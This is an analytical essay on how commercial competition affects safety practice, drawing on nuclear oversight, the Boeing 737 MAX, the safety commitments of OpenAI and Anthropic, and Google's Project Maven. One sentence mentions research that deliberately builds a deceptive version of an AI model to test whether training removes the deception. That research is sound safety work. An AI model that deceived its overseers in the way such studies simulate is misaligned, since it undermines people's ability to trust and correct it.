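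So competition does not automatically ruin a safety system. However, INPO was about twenty years old when the sales began, so the evidence does not show whether competing companies would have founded it. New reactor companies may provide a better test. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several nuclear start-ups are balking at joining INPO, although the American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that one company has joined. Start-ups competing to sell new designs may not want to open them to other companies' engineers. They might also think that rules written for large, old reactors do not suit them.

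Competition to sell electricity is mild. Customers cannot tell one plant's electricity from another's, and no company captures the market by generating it a month earlier. A company competing to release a new product first has a much stronger reason to hurry.

#### One accident could hurt every plant

Fear of a shared disaster probably explains the utilities' acceptance of INPO better than monopoly does. The NRC says the industry recognises that what one nuclear utility does affects all the others. A careless plant in one state could turn the public and regulators against well-run plants everywhere else, so the other utilities had good reason to let INPO interfere with the careless one.

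Devanney, a blogger who strongly favours INPO over the NRC, attributes this fear to the Price-Anderson Act, which makes reactor owners share the cost of compensating the public after a large accident. He argues that the law made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant could hardly get insurance today without joining INPO. The insurance requirement gives INPO real power, but the law seems less important in explaining why INPO was founded. In 1979, an owner owed at most $5 million per reactor for another company's accident, while the clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. Utilities had more to fear from losing permission to run their own plants.

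### Davis-Besse again

By 2001, the nuclear industry had run INPO for more than two decades. The NRC had become concerned about cracks in metal tubes that pass through the lids of some reactors, and it asked the plants at greatest risk to inspect the tubes by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant stopped for refuelling in the spring. The NRC's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant, but the agency compromised and let it run until 16 February 2002.

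In March, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. The acid had gone through more than six inches of steel, and only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the cooling water, which was at very high pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its coolant.

For years, the plant's staff had seen signs of trouble, including boric acid on the lid and airborne rust particles that repeatedly clogged filters. Engineers had proposed cutting openings to make the lid easier to inspect and clean, but the company kept postponing the work. INPO's teams visited throughout this period but did not prevent the damage. The NRC's inspector general later found that the agency had let the plant keep running largely to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy.

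The plant stayed shut for two years. In 2006, its operating company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

FirstEnergy earned money when the reactor ran and lost money when it stopped, even though it was not racing anyone to market. This complicates Hausman's explanation. Lost sales give managers a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to put off the inspections that would prevent them. Which reason is stronger depends on how likely the managers think an accident is, and at Davis-Besse they had underestimated the danger for years. Training could have helped them judge it better, but they should already have seen the clogged filters as a strong sign of danger.

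### How the race with Airbus shaped the 737 MAX

In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its main short-haul airliner. The following summer, American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing soon decided to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft.

The most detailed account of what followed is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it and harshly criticized both Boeing and its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But they relied heavily on Boeing's internal emails and test records, and on interviews with the managers responsible.

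Boeing's senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, called it an "excitement generator" and said one of the team's mantras was "the value of a day". In 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 work hours from tests of the aircraft's electronics to save money. After the first flight in 2016, the company gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to schedule.

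Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, because such training would have made the aircraft more expensive for airlines to adopt. In a contract signed in December 2011, it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 aircraft on order and an option to buy another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and almost $400 million on this contract alone. Teal told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

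The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly during normal flight.

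MCAS also put the training promise at risk. In June 2013, Boeing employees noted that calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. In March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove mentions of MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions.

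A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, faulty readings from a sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots could not keep the nose up.

#### What happened to the warnings

Boeing's staff had noticed most of the problems that mattered:

| Year | What Boeing staff found or asked | What followed |
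|---|---|---|
| 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and found the situation "catastrophic" | The result appeared in at least six internal documents, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots |
| 2013 | An engineer proposed a computer-based airspeed indicator that pilots could compare with the measured speed | Managers refused because of the cost and the risk to the simulator promise |
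| 2015 | An employee who represented the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor | Boeing delivered the aircraft with MCAS dependent on one sensor |
| 2016 | After a test flight, another engineer asked whether repeated MCAS activation was a safety issue | A colleague replied that he did not think so |
| 2018 | Ed Pierson, a senior factory supervisor, warned that schedule pressure was damaging quality | Boeing continued to increase production |

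The simulator test should have been especially worrying, since federal guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing said it had no obligation to share the documents containing the result.

However, qualified people sometimes looked at a concern and made an honest mistake in thinking it was minor. Teal said he had approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how long the test pilot had taken to respond. He relied on the programme's engineers but did not supervise them, telling investigators that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". Better training might have made the engineers more suspicious of the four-second assumption, but it would not have ensured that Teal heard their concerns.

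Pierson did reach a manager with authority, the general manager of the 737 programme, and told him that the military would halt production over problems like these. By Pierson's account, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Pierson's concerns were about the factory, and the crashes resulted mainly from the design of MCAS, so acting on his concerns might not have prevented them. But the exchange is good evidence of the pressure on people who wanted to slow down.

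#### The survey of the FAA's representatives

The FAA lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf whether aircraft meet its requirements, and relies on them to raise concerns from inside the company. These representatives have technical expertise and a formal duty to the public, but Boeing pays them. In a company survey in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. These figures could be too high or too low, because people who felt pressured may have been more willing to respond or more afraid to.

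At least four representatives knew about the 10-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Claims Journal (2020) reported that the FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation after the crashes, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on such representatives.

The regulator, the FAA, had similar problems. In a 2020 draft survey of its safety staff, 49% of respondents thought safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% named fear of retribution as a reason people did not report them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also documents cases in which FAA managers overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing. A regulator can make training more effective only if its managers are willing to act on what its trained staff tell them.

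#### A bad bargain for Boeing too

By January 2020, Boeing estimated that grounding the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion, far more than the $400 million it could have owed Southwest. If simulator training would have prevented the disaster, paying Southwest was worthwhile as long as the chance of such a disaster without the training was above about 2%. The threshold was probably higher, because a full calculation would include Boeing's other customers and any sales lost to Airbus. But the enormous potential loss did not guarantee caution. Teal received his reward after the first flight, more than two years before the first crash.

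Airbus overtook Boeing as the world's largest planemaker in 2019. A disaster at one aircraft maker could send customers to the other, so the two had less reason than the nuclear utilities to police each other.

### Which of these conditions AI development has

The nuclear system puts pressure on employers as well as employees. A plant has to keep its training accredited, and a bad inspection can embarrass its chief executive and raise its insurance costs. Most of the AI courses and fellowships described earlier train individuals, and a frontier developer does not lose permission to build a model if its staff have never attended one. Safety frameworks come closer to putting pressure on the developer, but each company writes its own.

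There are so few frontier developers that their chief executives could meet in one room and compare grades. Producing the grades would be harder. INPO borrows inspectors from other plants because they know what to look for, but an engineer on loan from a rival AI company would see valuable secrets. Independent specialists could carry out the inspections instead, and the White House Accord's outside audits could be a start. But an auditor the company chooses and pays could face some of the same pressure as Boeing's FAA representatives.

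AI also has no established equivalent of the count of unexpected reactor shutdowns, which helps nuclear inspectors see a plant getting worse before anyone is hurt. Bengio and colleagues found that AI incident reporting is still limited, so an AI inspector would often have to rely on the company's own account. The NRC can order a reactor to shut down, but the United States does not license frontier models the way it licenses reactors. An AI company can therefore reject an auditor's advice more easily than a utility can defy the NRC.

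It is less clear whether AI companies fear one another's accidents as nuclear utilities do. A catastrophe might lead governments to restrict every developer, including the careful ones, but a smaller failure might only send customers to a competitor, as the MAX crashes helped Airbus.

AI companies might still race even if they all feared the same catastrophe. In Gan's model, labs share the harm from any catastrophe but still race for the prize of arriving first. A nuclear utility could not win a comparable prize by skipping an inspection. AI companies could therefore copy INPO's training and inspections almost exactly and still need a common rule on how fast they develop AI.

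## Safety promises at OpenAI and Anthropic

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic knew the main arguments about AI risk years before most universities taught them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it was worried about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" and promised to stop competing with any careful, like-minded project that came close to building human-level AI before OpenAI did. Dario Amodei wrote most of the charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. He and six other former OpenAI employees later founded Anthropic, and the two companies have competed ever since.

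In the two-firm game, concern for the public did the most good when the person who set the release date had it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people with that concern either set the release date or worked closely with those who did.

### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of keeping humans in control of AI systems much smarter than they are. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI gave it four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

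Keeping this promise meant giving up chips that OpenAI could have used to train or run products. But if OpenAI's capacity doubled every year, a fifth of its July 2023 capacity, set aside for four years, would have been only about 5% of all the computing power it had in that time.

The team doesn't seem to have received even that much. In May 2024, Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They also said OpenAI had never made clear whether the 20% applied to each year or to the four years together. OpenAI has not published a figure for what the team received.

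The team no longer existed by the time of Fortune's report. Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". TIME reports that the chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the criticism and said the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks later.

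Leike was in a good position to know what his team had asked for and not received, but his explanation, that products came first, is a well-informed inference about other people's motives. OpenAI's leaders may also have doubted that the team's research would work. Relations were also strained because Sutskever had sat on the board that fired Altman in November 2023. OpenAI continued alignment research after it broke up the team. However, it had made a specific four-year promise and closed the team meant to benefit from it less than a year later.

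Altman's firing showed that a company's legal structure may do little to protect a decision that its staff and investors oppose. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. They said they had lost confidence in Altman, but they reinstated him five days later under pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's employees, many of whom held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had fired him resigned. The dispute wasn't about a particular unsafe product, so it isn't a direct test of whether the board could have stopped one. It does show that employees who know a lot about AI risk can also have a large financial interest in the company continuing to operate.

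### Days instead of months

OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 and making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. It released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had pressed safety staff to finish a new set of tests in time for the launch and invited employees to a launch party before the tests were done. One person told the newspaper that the company had "basically failed at the process".

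A member of the team that assesses catastrophic risks told the Post that the tests had taken one week, which was enough time to complete them, but that the schedule had been compressed. An OpenAI spokeswoman replied that the company "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The Financial Times reported a similar change in April 2025. People familiar with OpenAI's testing said the company now gave staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. They blamed pressure to release quickly and keep up with rivals. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into the tests. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that it balanced speed with thoroughness.

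Both sides may be partly right. A set of questions that once took people weeks can take a computer an afternoon. But automated tests look mainly for problems that somebody has already thought of, so they are a poor substitute for experts spending two months trying to get a model to misbehave. When METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published its results for OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, it cautioned that it had done the work in a relatively short time and that the model might be capable of more than the tests had shown.

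The evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing is fairly good, because it comes from several people over two years and OpenAI did not claim to have kept the old schedule. The evidence that it did so because of competition is weaker. The date of the GPT-4o launch fits a race with Google, but companies also time launches for publicity. Nobody has published an internal message showing that an OpenAI manager cut a test because of a rival, like the messages congressional investigators published about Boeing's decisions on simulator training.

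The testers in these reports knew what they would have done with more time. Their training did not let them move the launch date.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", and that their unusual governance structures were not enough to change this. They also pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

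The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Current and former staff could discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
- Companies would not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

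A Vox report in May prompted the first request. It said that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the letter, had refused the agreement when he left, although the equity at stake was most of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman apologised, and OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the terms. In response to the letter, the company said it agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff.

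All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. A course on recognising hazards would have been of limited use to someone in their position without protection for reporting them. California later provided some of this protection through SB 53, which took effect in 2026 and covers certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks.

The letter is strong evidence that staff thought speaking out was dangerous. It is weaker evidence about the financial motive, because the signatories described incentives rather than particular decisions. The thirteen signatories were also a small, self-selected part of the workforce. But the equity clause was in OpenAI's own paperwork, so readers did not have to take the signatories' word for it.

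### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which capabilities make a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In April 2025, the company added a clause saying it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The clause has conditions, and OpenAI decides whether they are met. The company said it would first confirm that real-world risks had changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

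OpenAI wrote that a rival's conduct could change how much protection it requires, so the evidence of a competitive motive here does not depend on inference by former staff. Such a policy is close to the definition of a best reply in game theory. The reasoning has some merit, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, a strict safeguard on OpenAI's model prevents less harm than it used to but is just as burdensome.

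But many companies can reason this way at the same time. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy included a similar exception in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, since Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If every company's policy has such an exception, one reckless competitor could lead all of them to loosen their safeguards.

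Conditional promises can sometimes help safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep pacing each other because each expects that breaking away would set off a race. OpenAI's clause could discourage a rival from breaking away in the same way, if that rival cared about what OpenAI did next. It would not discourage a developer that had no interest in pacing, and such a developer seems the most likely to trigger the clause.

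### The argument for a careful company at the frontier

Anthropic's founding argument for building AI despite its dangers is that powerful AI may be coming regardless, so "it's better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier" than to leave it to less careful developers (quoted in Lansing, 2026, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*).

The argument rests on three claims. The first is that the danger depends on who builds AI and how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk through their safeguards, tests and willingness to hold a model back. The second is that researchers need the most advanced models to study those models' problems. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* describes a 2023 plan by an Anthropic team to build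 a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, the company's AI model, and find out whether standard methods could remove the deception. The third is that a company with a leading product may be able to influence competitors and governments.

Critics dispute the word "regardless". Each new company at the frontier hires researchers, raises money and gives the others another rival to fear, so AI may arrive sooner partly because careful people believed it would arrive anyway. The race in Gan's model also becomes more dangerous as more labs join. But the added labs in the model are no more careful than the others, so it overstates the danger added by a company that does better safety work than its rivals.

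Anthropic's early history supports both sides. In 2022, the company had a working version of Claude and kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year and started a rush of investment in chatbots. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. It had given up a chance to be first, but its restraint delayed the rush by a few months at most.

Anthropic has influenced other developers' safety policies more visibly than the pace of AI development. It published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments were asking for such policies too, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Its record on legislation is also mixed. Lansing notes that the company opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and endorsed the weaker SB 53. But Anthropic's view of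 SB 1047 softened after amendments, and Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The founding argument also makes it hard for Anthropic to slow down. If its influence depends on being at the frontier, then falling behind is a loss for safety as well as for business. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists criticisms by Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who objected to a 2026 comment from the company that "you can't do safety from second place". An executive who believes this can care deeply about the public and still choose haste, because they expect losing to harm the public too. Concern for the public is then a reason for haste as well as against it, whereas in the two-firm game it was only a reason against.

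### How the promise to pause changed

Anthropic released the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. For example, a model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe would need much stronger security and protection against misuse. Anthropic promised to test its models regularly as they grew. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause training more powerful models until those safeguards were in place.

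Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. According to thezvi, one of Calvin's criticisms is that it abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company could not show that the risk was under control.

| | Policy of September 2023 | Version 3.0 of February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses the training of more powerful models | No automatic pause; a delay depends partly on Anthropic having a significant lead |
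| Rivals continue without safeguards | The pause still applies, except in an extreme emergency such as a rogue state scaling recklessly | Anthropic may continue too |
| The strictest safeguards | Anthropic binds itself to them | Anthropic recommends them for the whole industry |
| Public accountability | Anthropic reports on its tests and on any changes to the policy | Anthropic publishes safety goals and regular risk reports, some with outside review |

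Anthropic explained the change mainly by pointing to its rivals. It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made no sense to keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for, and that no company could achieve some of the highest security levels alone.

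The company's own explanation shows that competition affected this promise, so the claim doesn't depend on disappointed former staff. People still dispute whether the explanation is a good one.

In the three-team example, a careful leader made disaster more likely by leaving its rivals in a closer race, which is almost exactly Anthropic's argument. In Gan's model, however, catastrophe became less likely when one lab slowed sharply. Which model is closer to reality depends on how rivals would respond to a pause, which is unknown because nobody has tried a long enough one.

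Under the new condition about a lead, Version 3.0 keeps the promise of caution only for when the company is far ahead and has the least to lose by being careful. The promise no longer applies when competition is close, even though the public needs it most then.

Still, the old policy may not have protected the public as well as its text suggests. Anthropic could rewrite it at any time, and later did, and no outsider could enforce it. Before the rewrite, the policy did some good, because the threat of having to pause gave staff a deadline for building the stricter protections of the third safety level. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with those protections in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. A voluntary rule seems to have worked only while the company could meet it through hard work, without the risk of falling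 behind.

### Releases that the companies held back

Anthropic's strongest recent case of restraint came in April 2026, when it decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Instead, it gave access to large technology and security companies and to other organisations that maintain important software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. It wanted defenders to repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool. In June, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported that the company still hadn't released Mythos widely.

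Replying to Calvin, Amodei cites the delay, strict filters on questions about biology, support for limits on chip exports, a refusal to sell to companies based in China and a clash with the Pentagon. thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, agrees that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations forced the company to make them.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is evidence that it will give up sales when a release would be plainly dangerous and would also harm the company. It is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would handle a risk that is uncertain or would fall mostly on others, because here caution also served the company's interests. Criminals using Claude could have ruined Anthropic's reputation and led to lawsuits, and a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising. Amodei himself concedes that one could suggest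 ulterior motives for each item on his list. But any company in the same position would have those motives, and the public benefits from a withheld model whatever the reasons.

OpenAI has held back products as well. In July 2025, Altman postponed a model whose weights anyone could download, to allow more safety tests, because the company could not recall the weights once they were out. OpenAI released the model in August. In September 2026, the company limited the strongest hacking capabilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company also paused some training and shelved a release that summer and autumn.

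Astra is evidence on whether rivals undo a careful company's restraint. Five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, its closest competitor, OpenAI, had a model with dangerous cyber skills and restricted those skills too. That looks like the influence Anthropic's founders hoped for. But both companies may have faced the same worried governments and the same risk of lawsuits, in which case OpenAI might have acted without Anthropic's example. Either way, the restraint was not wasted, which is a better result than the two-firm game would suggest. However, the companies only limited who could use a finished model, and neither had to stop building the next one.

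### What the stock market listing added

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, opening at $111.50. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes the company as the first frontier AI company that the public can invest in. An ordinary public company would face strong pressure to put profit first. Anthropic designed its legal structure to reduce that pressure.

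Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, explains that the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This rule allows the board to choose safety but doesn't require it to. According to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?*, Anthropic warned investors that directors may resolve a conflict against the shareholders, and that the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision.

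The same freedom protects a board that chooses profit. No law requires an independent audit of whether the company serves its purpose. Shareholders can sue the board for neglecting that purpose, but only if they own at least 2% of the stock or $2 million worth, about 24,000 shares at the offer price of $83. People whom a dangerous model might hurt have no such right unless they own that much stock. OpenAI has a stricter rule on paper. CNA reports that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' interests, on questions of safety and security.

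#### Who can overrule whom

Two groups, rather than the ordinary shareholders, control Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors (four of seven, according to the Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026)). The seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

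The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) objects that public shareholders will have no voice and must trust the founders to do right by humanity. That is a reasonable complaint for an investor, but it is partly good news for the public, because shareholders who want an earlier release can't vote for one. Still, a great deal then depends on the values of the seven co-founders. Together they own about 10% of the company, which Khaleej Times valued at nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that they have committed to give away 80% of their wealth. This should weaken their personal motive for profit, though a founder who plans to spend a fortune on good causes may still want a larger one.

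The trust may be a weaker check than its majority suggests. After reading the prospectus, thezvi concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, which looks to him like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names the two members of the board's safety and risk committee as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from an industry that cannot sell a product until a regulator approves it. Neither has built AI systems, so both will depend on what Anthropic's staff tell them. Important information may not reach them, as happened at Boeing, where the chief project engineer approved a dangerous redesign without hearing what his own engineers knew.

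#### What Anthropic told investors about rivals

The prospectus devotes 93 pages to risks. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in it that safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less constrained rivals. This trade-off is central to the race models, and Anthropic describes it in a document that exposes the company to lawsuits if it misleads investors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes two related warnings. Models might develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, and a serious accident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry and lead to sweeping regulation. After Three Mile Island, nuclear utilities feared the same consequences from an accident at any one of them, which gave them a reason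 to inspect one another.

Companies fill these pages with everything that could conceivably go wrong, mainly to protect themselves in court, so a listed risk is poor evidence that managers expect it. A statement that caution could slow the company also does not prove that the company has ever been less cautious as a result. In *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

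The business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is better evidence of competitive pressure than the list of risks. thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. By his account, the company will let in outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. This is also the position in Version 3.0.

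#### The price of the next delay

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the real test of Anthropic's purpose will come when serving the public benefit is costly. Holding back a model could be costly because customers move quickly to the newest one. Yeni Şafak reported that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. If the company delayed its next model by three months and lost a tenth of its sales over that period, it would give up roughly $1.7 billion, based on the third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion in its accounts.

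Anthropic could afford a short delay. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice the $69.8 billion of purchases and leases due in the next twelve months. But its total commitments, almost all for computing power and infrastructure, come to about $895 billion, or thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The money from investors makes a short delay easier than it was when the company was small, but the contracts make a long one much harder, because Anthropic signed them expecting to keep growing very fast. A founder who wanted to stop for two years would have the votes to try it, but no obvious way to pay for the computing power already under contract.

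## Google, Anthropic and the Pentagon

When a supplier refuses a job, a government can hire another, as any customer can, but it can also punish the supplier. In 2018, Google's staff persuaded the company to give up a military contract, and other firms took over the work. In 2026, Anthropic refused to allow two military uses of its models, and the US government replaced it and tried to stop other companies from dealing with it.

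A person or firm that refuses a task can be replaced by another that accepts it. This possibility, called substitution, is a strong reason to doubt that trained developers can protect the public by saying no. But finding a replacement can take time and money, and the new supplier may have its own conditions.

### Project Maven

In 2017, American drones were recording far more video than military analysts could watch. The Department of Defense set up Project Maven to have software screen the footage first. People labelled objects in drone footage, and engineers used the labelled frames to train a neural network to recognise similar objects in new footage. The first version was meant to recognise 38 kinds of object that mattered in the fight against the Islamic State. The software flagged what it found, and an analyst decided what to do about it.

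Google supplied software and engineering help. It told staff the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Many employees learned of the project only when Gizmodo reported it in March 2018. Google called the work non-offensive because the software only flagged images for people to review. This did not reassure thousands of employees, since helping analysts find vehicles faster could also help them pass those vehicles on as targets.

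By early April, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. About 4,000 eventually signed, or roughly 5% of the 85,000 employees of Google's parent company. About a dozen employees, or one in 7,000, resigned over the project.

On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. Six days later, Pichai published AI principles in which Google pledged not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. Google would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

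This was a quick victory for a small minority. The contract was tiny for a company with revenue of more than $100 billion a year, while experienced AI researchers were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere. Google's staff could also talk to the press, unlike the atomic scientists who petitioned Truman in 1945.

An even smaller group also had some success. Bloomberg reported that nine engineers in the cloud business had refused to build an "air gap", which keeps a customer's data on machines physically separate from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for some sensitive government work, but managers postponed it. By 2024, the company was selling an air-gapped cloud that the US government had approved for top-secret work. Nobody outside Google can tell how much of the delay the engineers caused.

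The protest did not stop Project Maven. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took a leading role, and the defence start-up Anduril also worked on it. Amazon and Microsoft later became subcontractors. In 2024, Palantir won a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. An official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in February 2024 that Maven's software had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. There seems to be no public estimate of how long Google's exit delayed the programme, if it did.

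### How Google came back

Google at first lost some business because of its pledge. In October 2018, it dropped out of bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. Microsoft won the contract, which the Pentagon later cancelled. In December 2022, more than two years before it changed the pledge, Google returned to large-scale military work by joining Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle in a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion.

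Staff protests also became less effective. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people. The next month, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. About 5% of the laboratory's staff signed, a share similar to that for the Maven letter. TIME reported in August that the signatories had received no meaningful response.

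On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of applications it had promised not to pursue. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained in a blog post that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

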